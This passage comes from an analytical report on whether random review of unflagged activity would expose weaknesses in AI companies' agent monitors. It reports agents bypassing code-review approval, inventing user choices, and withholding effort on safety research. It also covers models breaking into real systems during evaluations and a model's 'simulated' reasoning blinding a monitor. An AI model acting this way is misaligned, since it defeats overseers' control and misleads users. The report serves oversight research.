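| One week | 50 | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| Three months | 650 | 0.46% | 8% |
| One year | 2,600 | 0.12% | 26% |

Showing 90% recall would take about 67,000 clean reviews, or 26 years of work. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.2% with a simple comparison of two periods would take 23,500 reviews per period, or nine years for each. The company would have replaced both the agents and the monitor long before then.

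Fifty reviews a week would still help find common failures. A fault affecting 6% of unflagged sessions would very probably turn up in the first week, and one affecting one session in 850 would probably turn up within a year. A bug that hid a whole category of work from the monitor might well be that common, and reviewers could find it if they drew their sample from all activity rather than from the monitor's own log.

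### What METR's reviews add

Outside evaluators can see evidence that the public cannot. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised draft. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risks from misaligned agents working inside those companies. Taking part in such an assessment is a form of openness, but it is different from publishing a coverage rate or the results of a random sample.

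On October 20, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

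The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good reason to read the published rates cautiously, since outsiders would have formed too favourable a view even though Anthropic had been unusually open about its gaps.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check its figures against the monitoring system. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not change its conclusions.

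Anthropic had already announced better terms for later reviews. On October 15, it said that six METR staff would get access to internal tools and systems close to that of its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

However, Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential facts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not monitoring, but it shows how such terms can work. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster, so readers had to take much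 of the reasoning on trust.

Small details of wording can also matter. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* in April 2026 and clarified three days later that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. That attack could not have shown whether activity reached the component.

### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Cost is a reasonable explanation for small samples. Reviewing 67,000 agent sessions would keep about 19 people busy for a year if each review took half an hour, or about 75 people if each took two hours. Most of them would spend nearly all their time reviewing harmless work.

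But a large AI company could staff this if it thought the answer important enough. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A smaller programme of 3,000 half-hour reviews a month would need about ten people. It would probably reveal if the monitor was missing several times as much as it caught, though it would not prove that recall was high.

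Privacy is a stronger objection to sampling customers' sessions than internal ones. Reviewers have some reason to suspect a flagged session, whereas a random sample consists mostly of innocent people's work. Some customers also have agreements that Anthropic will keep none of their data, so their sessions can't be sampled later. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

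For internal agents, the company owns the work and already has people reading some of it. It could restrict random reviews to staff with the right clearance and leave out personnel matters, as long as it reported what it had left out. Privacy also doesn't explain why a company would withhold the totals, because disclosing that reviewers read 3,000 sessions and found three bad ones would not reveal whose sessions they were.

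The case for keeping details of the monitor secret is stronger. An agent that learned which traffic its monitor samples at 0.02% could choose to misbehave there. Anthropic published its rates but withheld the simple ways to disable monitoring, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. When OpenAI published its coverage, its researchers judged that encouraging other companies to monitor their agents was more important than secrecy.

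This reasoning doesn't apply to a random sample that people read. Every session has the same chance of selection, so an agent that knows the rate still can't choose to misbehave in a session that is less likely to be read. Publishing detailed descriptions of the missed cases could reveal a weakness, but publishing only the counts would not.

Companies may also withhold sampling results to avoid looking less safe than their competitors. A company that reported 3,000 clean reviews would have to admit that its monitor's recall could be as low as 29%. A competitor that reported only 99.9% coverage would look much safer, even if its monitor was worse. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make standardized claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or refute. An agreed way to report random samples would help, because every company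 would then have to report an uncomfortable upper limit on what its monitor misses, for the same reason.

A report on sampling below the alert threshold would have to define the sampling frame as well as give the counts. After Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three security incidents, the Office of Representative Casar pressed the company to say which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth incident.

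## Random samples of live activity on platforms and in AI products

Video and social media companies have for years published estimates of how much of what users see breaks their rules. They draw a sample of what users saw, whether or not a monitor had flagged it, and reviewers decide how much of it broke the rules. AI companies have not published this kind of figure.

### How platforms sample views

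YouTube samples videos that people have viewed and sends them to reviewers to estimate its violative view rate, the share of all views that went to videos it should have removed. It has measured this rate since 2017. The first rate it published was 0.16% to 0.18%, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017 (YouTube, 2021).

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a similar figure called prevalence. It also samples views, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Sampling views makes sense for posts, which do harm by being seen. It would suit AI agents less well, because an agent can delete a database while nobody is watching. For agents, a company would do better to sample sessions or actions.

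Prevalence differs from the false omission rate. Facebook lists four reasons why people see a harmful post: nobody has detected it yet, it is waiting for review, a reviewer wrongly left it up, or nobody ever detects or reports it. Prevalence counts all four, so it includes wrongly dismissed alerts, which a sample of unflagged cases misses. But a rise in prevalence doesn't show which stage failed.

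Facebook used to emphasize a more flattering number, the share of removed hate speech that its systems found before any user reported it. That share rose from 23.6% to more than 97%, but Facebook (2021) conceded that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". If the systems find 97 posts, users report three and another 900 stay up, the share is still 97%. OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' reports has much the same weakness.

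Violations are rare enough to make plain random sampling expensive. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, explains that YouTube needs about 100 violating videos in a sample to estimate the rate to within 20%. At a rate of 0.17%, that means reviewing about 59,000 videos. YouTube therefore picks videos with probability

*q* ∝ *p* × √*g*(*s*)

where *p* is the video's share of views, *s* is its score from a classifier and *g*(*s*) is the share of videos with that score that break the rules. It then weights the results to undo the uneven selection. A video with a 1% chance of breaking the rules is 10 times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular one with a 0.01% chance. Sampling in direct proportion to the risk would make it 100 times as likely and leave very few reviews for the low scorers.

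Liu also warns that some verdicts arrive late or never, a problem any company reviewing agent sessions would face. If reviewers start with the highest scores, the unfinished cases will mostly have low scores. Staff can correct for that by weighting each score group by its known size. But if violations take longer to confirm than harmless videos, leaving out the unfinished cases makes the violation rate look too low, and staff can't correct for that. Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing. With agents, the unfinished cases would probably be the longest and most confusing transcripts.

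### When the measurement changes

Such a series can move for many different reasons, as Meta's recent figures show. The table combines Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, with its later *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which runs to the second quarter of 2026.

| Content | Earlier prevalence | Later prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07% (Q3 2025) | 0.09–0.11% (Q4 2025) | Reviewer training and workflow |
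| Violent and graphic, Facebook | 0.19–0.20% (Q3 2025) | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | Adjusted detection technology |
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) | Real-world events |
| Violent and graphic, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) | Real-world events |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) | Language models closing enforcement gaps |

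The measured rate in the first row rose by about half, which Meta attributes to how reviewers labelled the samples. The published ranges are only 0.01 or 0.02 points wide, so they don't reflect how much a change in labelling could shift the rate. YouTube warns that its 95% intervals also leave out reviewer error.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also gives training and workflow changes as the main reason for several increases. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in measured violent content on Facebook to better labelling, rather than to more such content on the platform. That may well be right, but it implies that the earlier values were too low. Meta could state how much too low they were if the retrained reviewers also relabelled part of the previous quarter's sample.

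The fall in the last row is also hard to interpret. Meta credits the language models it now uses for enforcement, but it had announced in March that it was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Some of the fall could therefore come from the change in how content is labeled.

Changes to the rules also make figures from different periods hard to compare. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, and the violative view rate rose slightly. Google's *Transparency Report* says to expect this whenever the guidelines cover something new. Meta, by contrast, announced steps to allow more speech in January 2025. If 10 of 10,000 sampled views break the old rules and new rules permit three of them, prevalence falls by 30% even though users see the same posts. A company can make the figures comparable by labeling one quarter's sample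 under both sets of rules. An AI company would need to do the same whenever it changed what its agents may do without asking.

Outsiders can check very little of this sampling. Meta publishes its report voluntarily and gives prevalence for five policy areas, according to Kieran Maynard, who compiles the data. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) identified only three companies that published prevalence (Facebook, YouTube and Snap) and described Facebook's exact method as unclear. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) describes an audit that compared two of Meta's successive data files and found inconsistencies in 113 of 2,633 quantities. Comparing files can expose clerical mistakes like these, but checking the labels would require access to the sampled posts.

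Small rates can also be too reassuring. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* points out that a hate speech prevalence of 0.02% or 0.03% can still mean millions of people encounter it every day.

### Daily samples at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of such a system. It describes how Pinterest staff have measured prevalence every day for more than a year. A computer draws a weighted random sample of the day's content, favouring items with many views and high risk scores, and a language model labels each item. Because high scores were favoured, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations. The prevalence figures correlate only weakly with confirmed reports from users.

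Because the estimate corrects for the weighting, it should remain valid when the risk scores drift. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse at separating good items from bad. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but its interval became 63% wider.

Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area and can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. This is far more sensitive than the earlier examples, in which even a doubling was hard to detect with 3,000 reviews a month. Much of the difference must come from how common the violations are. By the usual formula, detecting a 5% change between two weeks requires finding about 6,300 violations in each week. For a policy area with 10,000 labels a day, that is 9% of the week's labels. If only one item in 1,000 were a violation and the sample were unweighted, the same 70,000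 weekly labels would include about 70 violations, and Pinterest could detect only rises of about 50% or more.

More labels don't always help, either. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, labelling quality and changes in topic move the daily figure more than sampling error does. They therefore send a random part of each sample to human reviewers and regularly retest the labelling model on cases that experts have settled. When the weekly figure jumps, they relabel the same items and have experts examine the finds that influenced the figure most.

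They treat unexpected rises as suspect because labelling errors usually push the figure up when violations are rare. This is sensible, but a new version of the labelling model that misses more violations would push the figure down, so unexpected falls deserve the same check.

### What 8,600 coding sessions contained

No AI company appears to publish a series like these for its agents. The nearest equivalent is a 2026 study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from the public SWE-chat collection and the researchers' own work. An AI judge checked the transcripts for two behaviours, without relying on a monitor to flag them first.

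The researchers called it overselling when an agent led the user to believe that its work was more complete or better tested than the transcript supported. In one session, a tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented 16 decisions and saved them in a file as the user's choices.

The other behaviour was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its own work without permission. One agent needed a person's approval to merge its code. It removed that requirement, merged the code and then put the requirement back.

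The judge marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live system. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. The agents' reasoning often suggested impatience. Before disabling a check, they tended to call this pragmatic, especially when they considered the change small.

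To build the judge, the researchers had one model draft detailed instructions, which they rewrote by hand. They ran these on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read cases marked as severe, compared the results with a small set they had labelled themselves, and revised again. A model from a different developer then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and used them to improve the instructions.

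This process is good at removing false positives, which was its main purpose. False positives matter because if the judge wrongly marked just 0.5% of the harmless sessions as severe, about a quarter of the 1.9% would be false. The process is much worse at finding cases the judge missed. The second model argued only against severe verdicts, so it couldn't recover a severe case that the judge had passed. A sample of 100 random sessions would contain only about two cases of severe monitor evasion, too few to measure how many the judge catches. The researchers also found lies of omission harder to detect, because the judge has to check the whole transcript for something that isn't there. The true rates could therefore be higher than the published ones.

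The sample is a bigger limitation than the judge. Neither source is a random sample of all coding work, and a single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion. Without that user's cases, the rate would be roughly 1%, unless that user also supplied a large share of the sessions. That user's projects had explicit rules about code review, which gave the agents more rules to break. Many other sessions had no review, so they could not contain evasion. The rate among sessions with code review would be higher, and more useful to a company that reviews all its code.

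### Why alert counts are not comparable

OpenAI's monitor raised at most one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions. If 1.9% of sessions involved severe monitor evasion, 20,000 sessions would contain 380 cases. Comparing these figures is not enough to conclude that the monitor catches fewer than one case in 300.

The division is meaningful only if both numbers count the same thing. The study's judge rated each session by its worst moment, even if the agent later fixed the problem. It could also count code that went live without review as severe, whatever the agent's motive. A company monitor designed to detect sabotage or escape attempts might correctly give the same session a low rating. The users also differ, and an agent working for an OpenAI engineer has different tools, permissions and review rules from one working on a stranger's hobby project. An alert count also includes only the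 cases the monitor flagged, whereas the study used its judge to search for every case.

OpenAI could make a fair comparison with little work by applying the study's instructions to a few hundred random internal sessions. If 1.9% of them contained severe monitor evasion, a sample of 300 would include about six cases on average and have a 99.7% chance of including at least one. OpenAI could also run its own monitor on the public transcripts and count the severe cases it flags.

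### Old conversations, new model

A sample of live activity measures a model only after people have started using it, but OpenAI uses real conversations to test models before release. AI Productivity's *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production* describes how the company takes ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the model's original response and has an unreleased model write a new one. Automated monitors then scan the new responses for deception and other misbehaviour.

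OpenAI calls this method production evaluation. It revealed that GPT-5.1 was doing sums with its web browsing tool while presenting the result as though it had searched for something. A team writing test questions might never have thought to check for this behaviour, which OpenAI named "calculator hacking".

Having the old and new models answer the same conversations also rules out a change in users or topics as the cause of a difference between them, which a plain monthly sample can't do. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations and the new one in 0.2%. If they misbehave in entirely different conversations, showing the difference takes about 23,500 conversations, as many as each of two separate samples would need. If the new model misbehaves in every conversation where the old one did and in an equal number of others, about 7,800 are enough.

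Regenerated answers are limited as evidence because the earlier part of the conversation took place with the old model, and users may treat the new one differently once they get to know it. The misbehaviour rate applies to ordinary use only if the conversations are a random sample of it. Automated monitors label the answers, so both models' results will leave out any misbehaviour the monitors can't recognise.

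Regenerating one answer is much easier than repeating a long agent task, because once the new agent runs a different command, the old transcript no longer shows what would have happened next. For coding work, a company could restore the files and tools to their state at the start of the session and let the new agent do the whole task. If the original agent sent emails or changed a live database, the company would need to simulate the email system or database.

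### Following models over time

In the best-known attempt to track a deployed model, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the study's first version, its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that the model had become less capable.

Two computer scientists at Princeton noticed that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really checking. Both would have scored about 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. The original researchers had also counted code as a failure if it wouldn't run exactly as written, and the June version had started adding formatting marks around its code. These changes could still break software built on the model,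 but they didn't show that the model had lost an ability.

Because the questions stayed the same, the 2023 study could rule out a shift in users as the cause. But the researchers chose the questions themselves and graded most answers automatically, so the results couldn't show how often real users encountered the change. The 2026 tests of AI judges described earlier also used fixed cases and have the same strength and weakness.

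Another study tracked agents' behaviour in real coding sessions. The overall rate of misbehaviour fell over time, but broken constraints and agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up a growing share of what remained. Such cases can become less frequent even as their share grows. For example, if misbehaviour falls from 10% of sessions to 6% and the share involving broken constraints rises from 20% to 30%, sessions with broken constraints fall from 2% of all sessions to 1.8%.

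Better models or clearer instructions from users could explain the overall fall. The mix of tools may matter too. Command-line agents were more likely to break constraints and do damage beyond the task, while agents in code editors more often wrote faulty code. If people moved from editors to the command line, broken constraints would make up a larger share of problems even if neither kind of agent had changed.

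Misbehaviour also tended to persist from one session to the next in the same project, which reduces the effective sample size. To find out whether the agent itself had changed, researchers would have to run the old and new versions from the same starting point in randomly selected projects.

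## Failures that set off no alert

OpenAI and Anthropic have described several failures that none of their monitors flagged. For five of these, they have published enough detail to consider whether reviewing a random sample of unflagged activity would have found the problem sooner. The answer depends on whether the sampling frame included the activity, whether a reviewer would have recognised the problem, and how many reviews it would have taken.

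### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. A sample of 0.02%, the lowest rate at which Anthropic's monitors read internal traffic, would have included about 26,600 of the 133 million exchanges in that traffic.

It's not clear that anyone would have drawn that sample. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off. Anthropic later admitted that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web. Staff who used the report to choose where to sample would have left the contractors out.

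If the contractors had been on the list, detecting the fault would have depended on what reviewers checked. A reviewer who looked up the classifier's verdict on each exchange could have found the fault in the first exchange, because no verdict existed. This works only if the classifiers normally record verdicts on harmless exchanges too. If they log only flags, an exchange they cleared looks the same as one they never processed.

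A reviewer who only read the sampled conversations would almost certainly have found nothing. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human turn from the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad answers. Even if each of the remaining 62 ran to ten exchanges, the sample would have had only about a 12% chance of including any part of one. Staff found that only a handful of those 62 were potentially dual-use, meaning they could serve either legitimate research or weapons work.

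Counting alerts would have taken much less work. Excluding those from Anthropic's own teams, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 440 transcripts, or about nine a week. If working classifiers had flagged as many, at random times, the chance of a week with no flags would have been about one in 10,000. Red-teaming probably comes in bursts, so staff might have needed several weeks without flags to be sure something was wrong, but not eleven months. They would have had to count the contractors' alerts separately, since a company-wide total could have looked normal throughout. Testing the classifiers with a planted case would have shown within minutes whether they were working.

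The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends that a separate service write a receipt for every request, whatever the classifier's settings. A computer can then compare the receipts with the requests and report any gap. Metro Bank adopted much the same check after its date error.

Anthropic concluded that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Another problem on the same platforms supported this conclusion. In the same month that the gap closed, an outside tip alerted the company that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work.

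### Agents that held back

In an Anthropic experiment, several Claude agents shared a notebook while looking for training data that seems harmless to monitors but makes a model misbehave. Researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed the work through automated scores, the data itself and the agents' summaries.

According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, one agent became uneasy about finding ways past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to refine known methods instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this decision in the notebook. Other agents then did the same. The scores stayed normal, but after three days someone thought progress was slower than expected and opened the notebook.

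A sampling frame that included research agents would have contained these sessions. Recognising the problem would have been harder, because an agent that improves an existing method looks like an agent doing its job. The reviewer would have needed to compare the work with the assignment, or to read the agent's reasoning or the notebook, where the agent had stated its decision plainly.

Reviewers might also have disagreed about whether it was a problem at all. Anthropic found it troubling that agents had withheld effort on safety research and that the habit had spread. The blogger thezvi asks whether Anthropic would want Claude to help invent new ways to corrupt a model, and suspects a failure of process or trust, not of alignment, but agrees that an agent that refuses should say so openly. This suggests asking reviewers instead to record whether the agent did what it was asked and reported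 what it left out. They can usually answer that without deciding whether its motives were good.

The number of reviews needed depends heavily on how staff draw the sample. Suppose the agents held back in 100 of the million sessions the company runs each month. A random sample of 3,000 sessions would have about a 26% chance of including at least one of the 100, and staff would have to review 30,000 for a 95% chance. But once half the project's sessions were affected, five drawn at random from that project would have a 97% chance of including at least one affected session. Agents that share a notebook also share habits, so reading a session or two from every project is a good way to find problems like this one.

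Anthropic argues in its risk report that people would notice severe project-level slowdowns. The incident gives that some support, since somebody noticed within three days. But agents that held back a little less, or kept their reasons out of the notebook, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Evaluations with a live connection

During tests of hacking ability, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left the connection open.

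According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By the next day it had found all three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In a letter to the company, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is hard to dispute, given how lightly Anthropic had been checking its evaluations.

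The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had a 12% chance of including at least one of the six. Reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. Each of the six runs contained 10 to 34 hours of active work. Even at one hour per run, reading 55,000 would take about 31 people a full year.

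A reviewer could also have read the right transcript and missed the problem. The models' task was to attack a system, so an attack would not stand out unless the reviewer realised that the target was real. Anthropic later used the three incidents to test its offline monitor and auto mode, a Claude Code feature that can block an action before it runs.

| Model involved | Offline monitor | Auto mode |
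|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident after the model described the harm | Would have blocked 7% |

Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from 1%.

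People can also rely too heavily on a model's own account of its actions. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later decided that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. When separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at the results of its actions one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. Reviewers should therefore probably look at an agent's actions and their results before reading its explanation.

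Random reviews would also have been more likely to find something more common than a break-in. In August, Anthropic ran monitors over its recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. If 1% of runs had unexpectedly reached the internet, 300 random reviews would probably have included one of them. Anthropic now asks its partners to test the connection before every evaluation, which requires no transcript reviews.

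### Searching old transcripts

AI companies now carry out look-backs much as banks do. Anthropic's three searches differed greatly in size:

| Search | Material searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor traffic | 133 million exchanges | 1,197 transcripts flagged, no clearly concerning misuse found |
| Cyber evaluations, July | 141,006 runs | Three incidents |
| Wider search for internet access | About 481 million transcripts | Four incidents, all already known |

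Anthropic used AI agents for the July search because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which staff came across in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The incident dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

The speed was probably worth it because the affected organisations needed to know. But the figure of 141,006 covered only what the search had found, and it was easy to mistake for a complete count. To check whether it was complete, staff would have needed a separate record of every evaluation the company had run.

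In the fourth incident, the model accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it. A fault in the test software kept the run going, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A simple alert for failed attempts to quit would have drawn someone's attention before or during the break-in.

In the wider search, a first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer reading. Random sampling could do little to check for cases the first stage missed, because it set aside about 472 million transcripts. Ruling out 1,000 missed cases among them would require reviewing roughly 1.4 million of them and finding none. Planting known cases in the material would be a more practical test.

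The contractor search has a smaller gap. Staff read the 62 unexplained transcripts but only 30 randomly chosen ones from red-teaming. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. That person's misuse could look just like red-teaming. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts and all were innocent, as many as 34 of the 378 could still have been misuse. Staff could have closed this gap by reading the other 348, which would not have taken long.

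None of this works without records. In another case in Anthropic's August report, an agent that offline monitoring did not cover deleted many other jobs on a computing cluster. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* notes that the team could not determine what the agent had intended because logs were missing.

### An update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should not have. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

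OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company's usual tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. It had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have rewarded flattery.

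The conversations could have been available to sample, and affected replies were common, but they were hard to recognise. A warm reply to someone's business plan is not obviously a fault, and a reviewer who saw only that reply could not know that the previous week's model would have pointed out the plan's flaws. Reviewers may also like flattery as much as users do.

If reviewers had clear instructions, a fairly small sample would be enough. Detecting a rise in overly flattering replies from 10% to 20% takes about 200 reviews of each version. A better method is to give both versions the same prompts and have reviewers pick the more flattering reply without knowing which version wrote it. If they pick the new version 65% of the time, about 85 pairs are enough. OpenAI's later method of replaying old conversations with a new model would work well for this, as long as someone thinks to ask reviewers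 about flattery.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three separate faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 made this more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. The other two faults began on August 25 and disrupted how some servers chose the next word. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

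Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The company said its evaluations missed it partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also overlapped and affected different systems at different rates, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, a month after that fault began, and took about two more weeks to finish the repair everywhere.

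Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could access and sample, especially among those that users had not reported. A user report is a kind of alert, so reviewing only reported conversations could show what had annoyed people but not how common it was.

A reviewer would have spotted Thai characters in an English answer at once. The misrouted requests were much harder, because every model gives some poor answers. For illustration, say 5% of ordinary answers are poor and misrouting doubles that to 10%:

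| Comparison | Share of poor answers | Reviews needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, 0.8% misrouted | 5% and 5.04% | About 4.7 million |
| Before and after, 16% misrouted | 5% and 5.8% | About 12,500 |
| Correctly routed and misrouted | 5% and 10% | About 430 |

About 375 random reviews would have been enough to include a misrouted request in the first weeks, but the reviewer would have had no reason to suspect a fault. Grouping the answers by server makes the fault far easier to see. Staff only need to record which server handled each request and compare the groups routinely; they don't have to suspect a particular server first.

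### Coverage, recognition and slow decline

The contractor gap was a coverage fault, like the Western Union transfers that U.S. Bank never scored. The break-ins during evaluations were mainly coverage faults too, although the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 run even if it had been run on the transcripts. The research agents' decision to hold back was unrecognised behaviour, recorded in a notebook that nobody was reading. The GPT-4o update and the server faults were diffuse declines, in which many answers got somewhat worse and few were bad enough to flag.

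| Failure | Random reviews needed | Cheaper check |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor classifiers | 1, if reviewers look for a verdict | Count alerts by channel |
| Agents holding back | 30,000 across the company | Read a session or two from each project |
| Break-ins during evaluations | 55,000 | Test the connection first |
| GPT-4o update | 200 for each version | Give both versions the same prompts |
| Misrouted requests | 4.7 million before and after | Compare servers |

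The figures for the agents, the GPT-4o update and the misrouted requests depend on invented rates, so only their rough size matters. In every case a targeted check would have been easier than a plain random sample, but most of these checks are obvious only in hindsight. A random sample needs less foresight, though reviewers still have to know what a normal session looks like and what the agent was supposed to do.

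Like the banks' enforcement files, these five cases are a selected set, so they can't show how often sampling would catch a silent failure. Users complained about two of them, and a competitor's disclosure led to the discovery of another. A failure that bothers no users and resembles nothing in the news could last much longer. Companies also withhold some cases. Anthropic removed one incident from the public version of its August report. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 review the draft, and that the copy rated this incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models are aligned.
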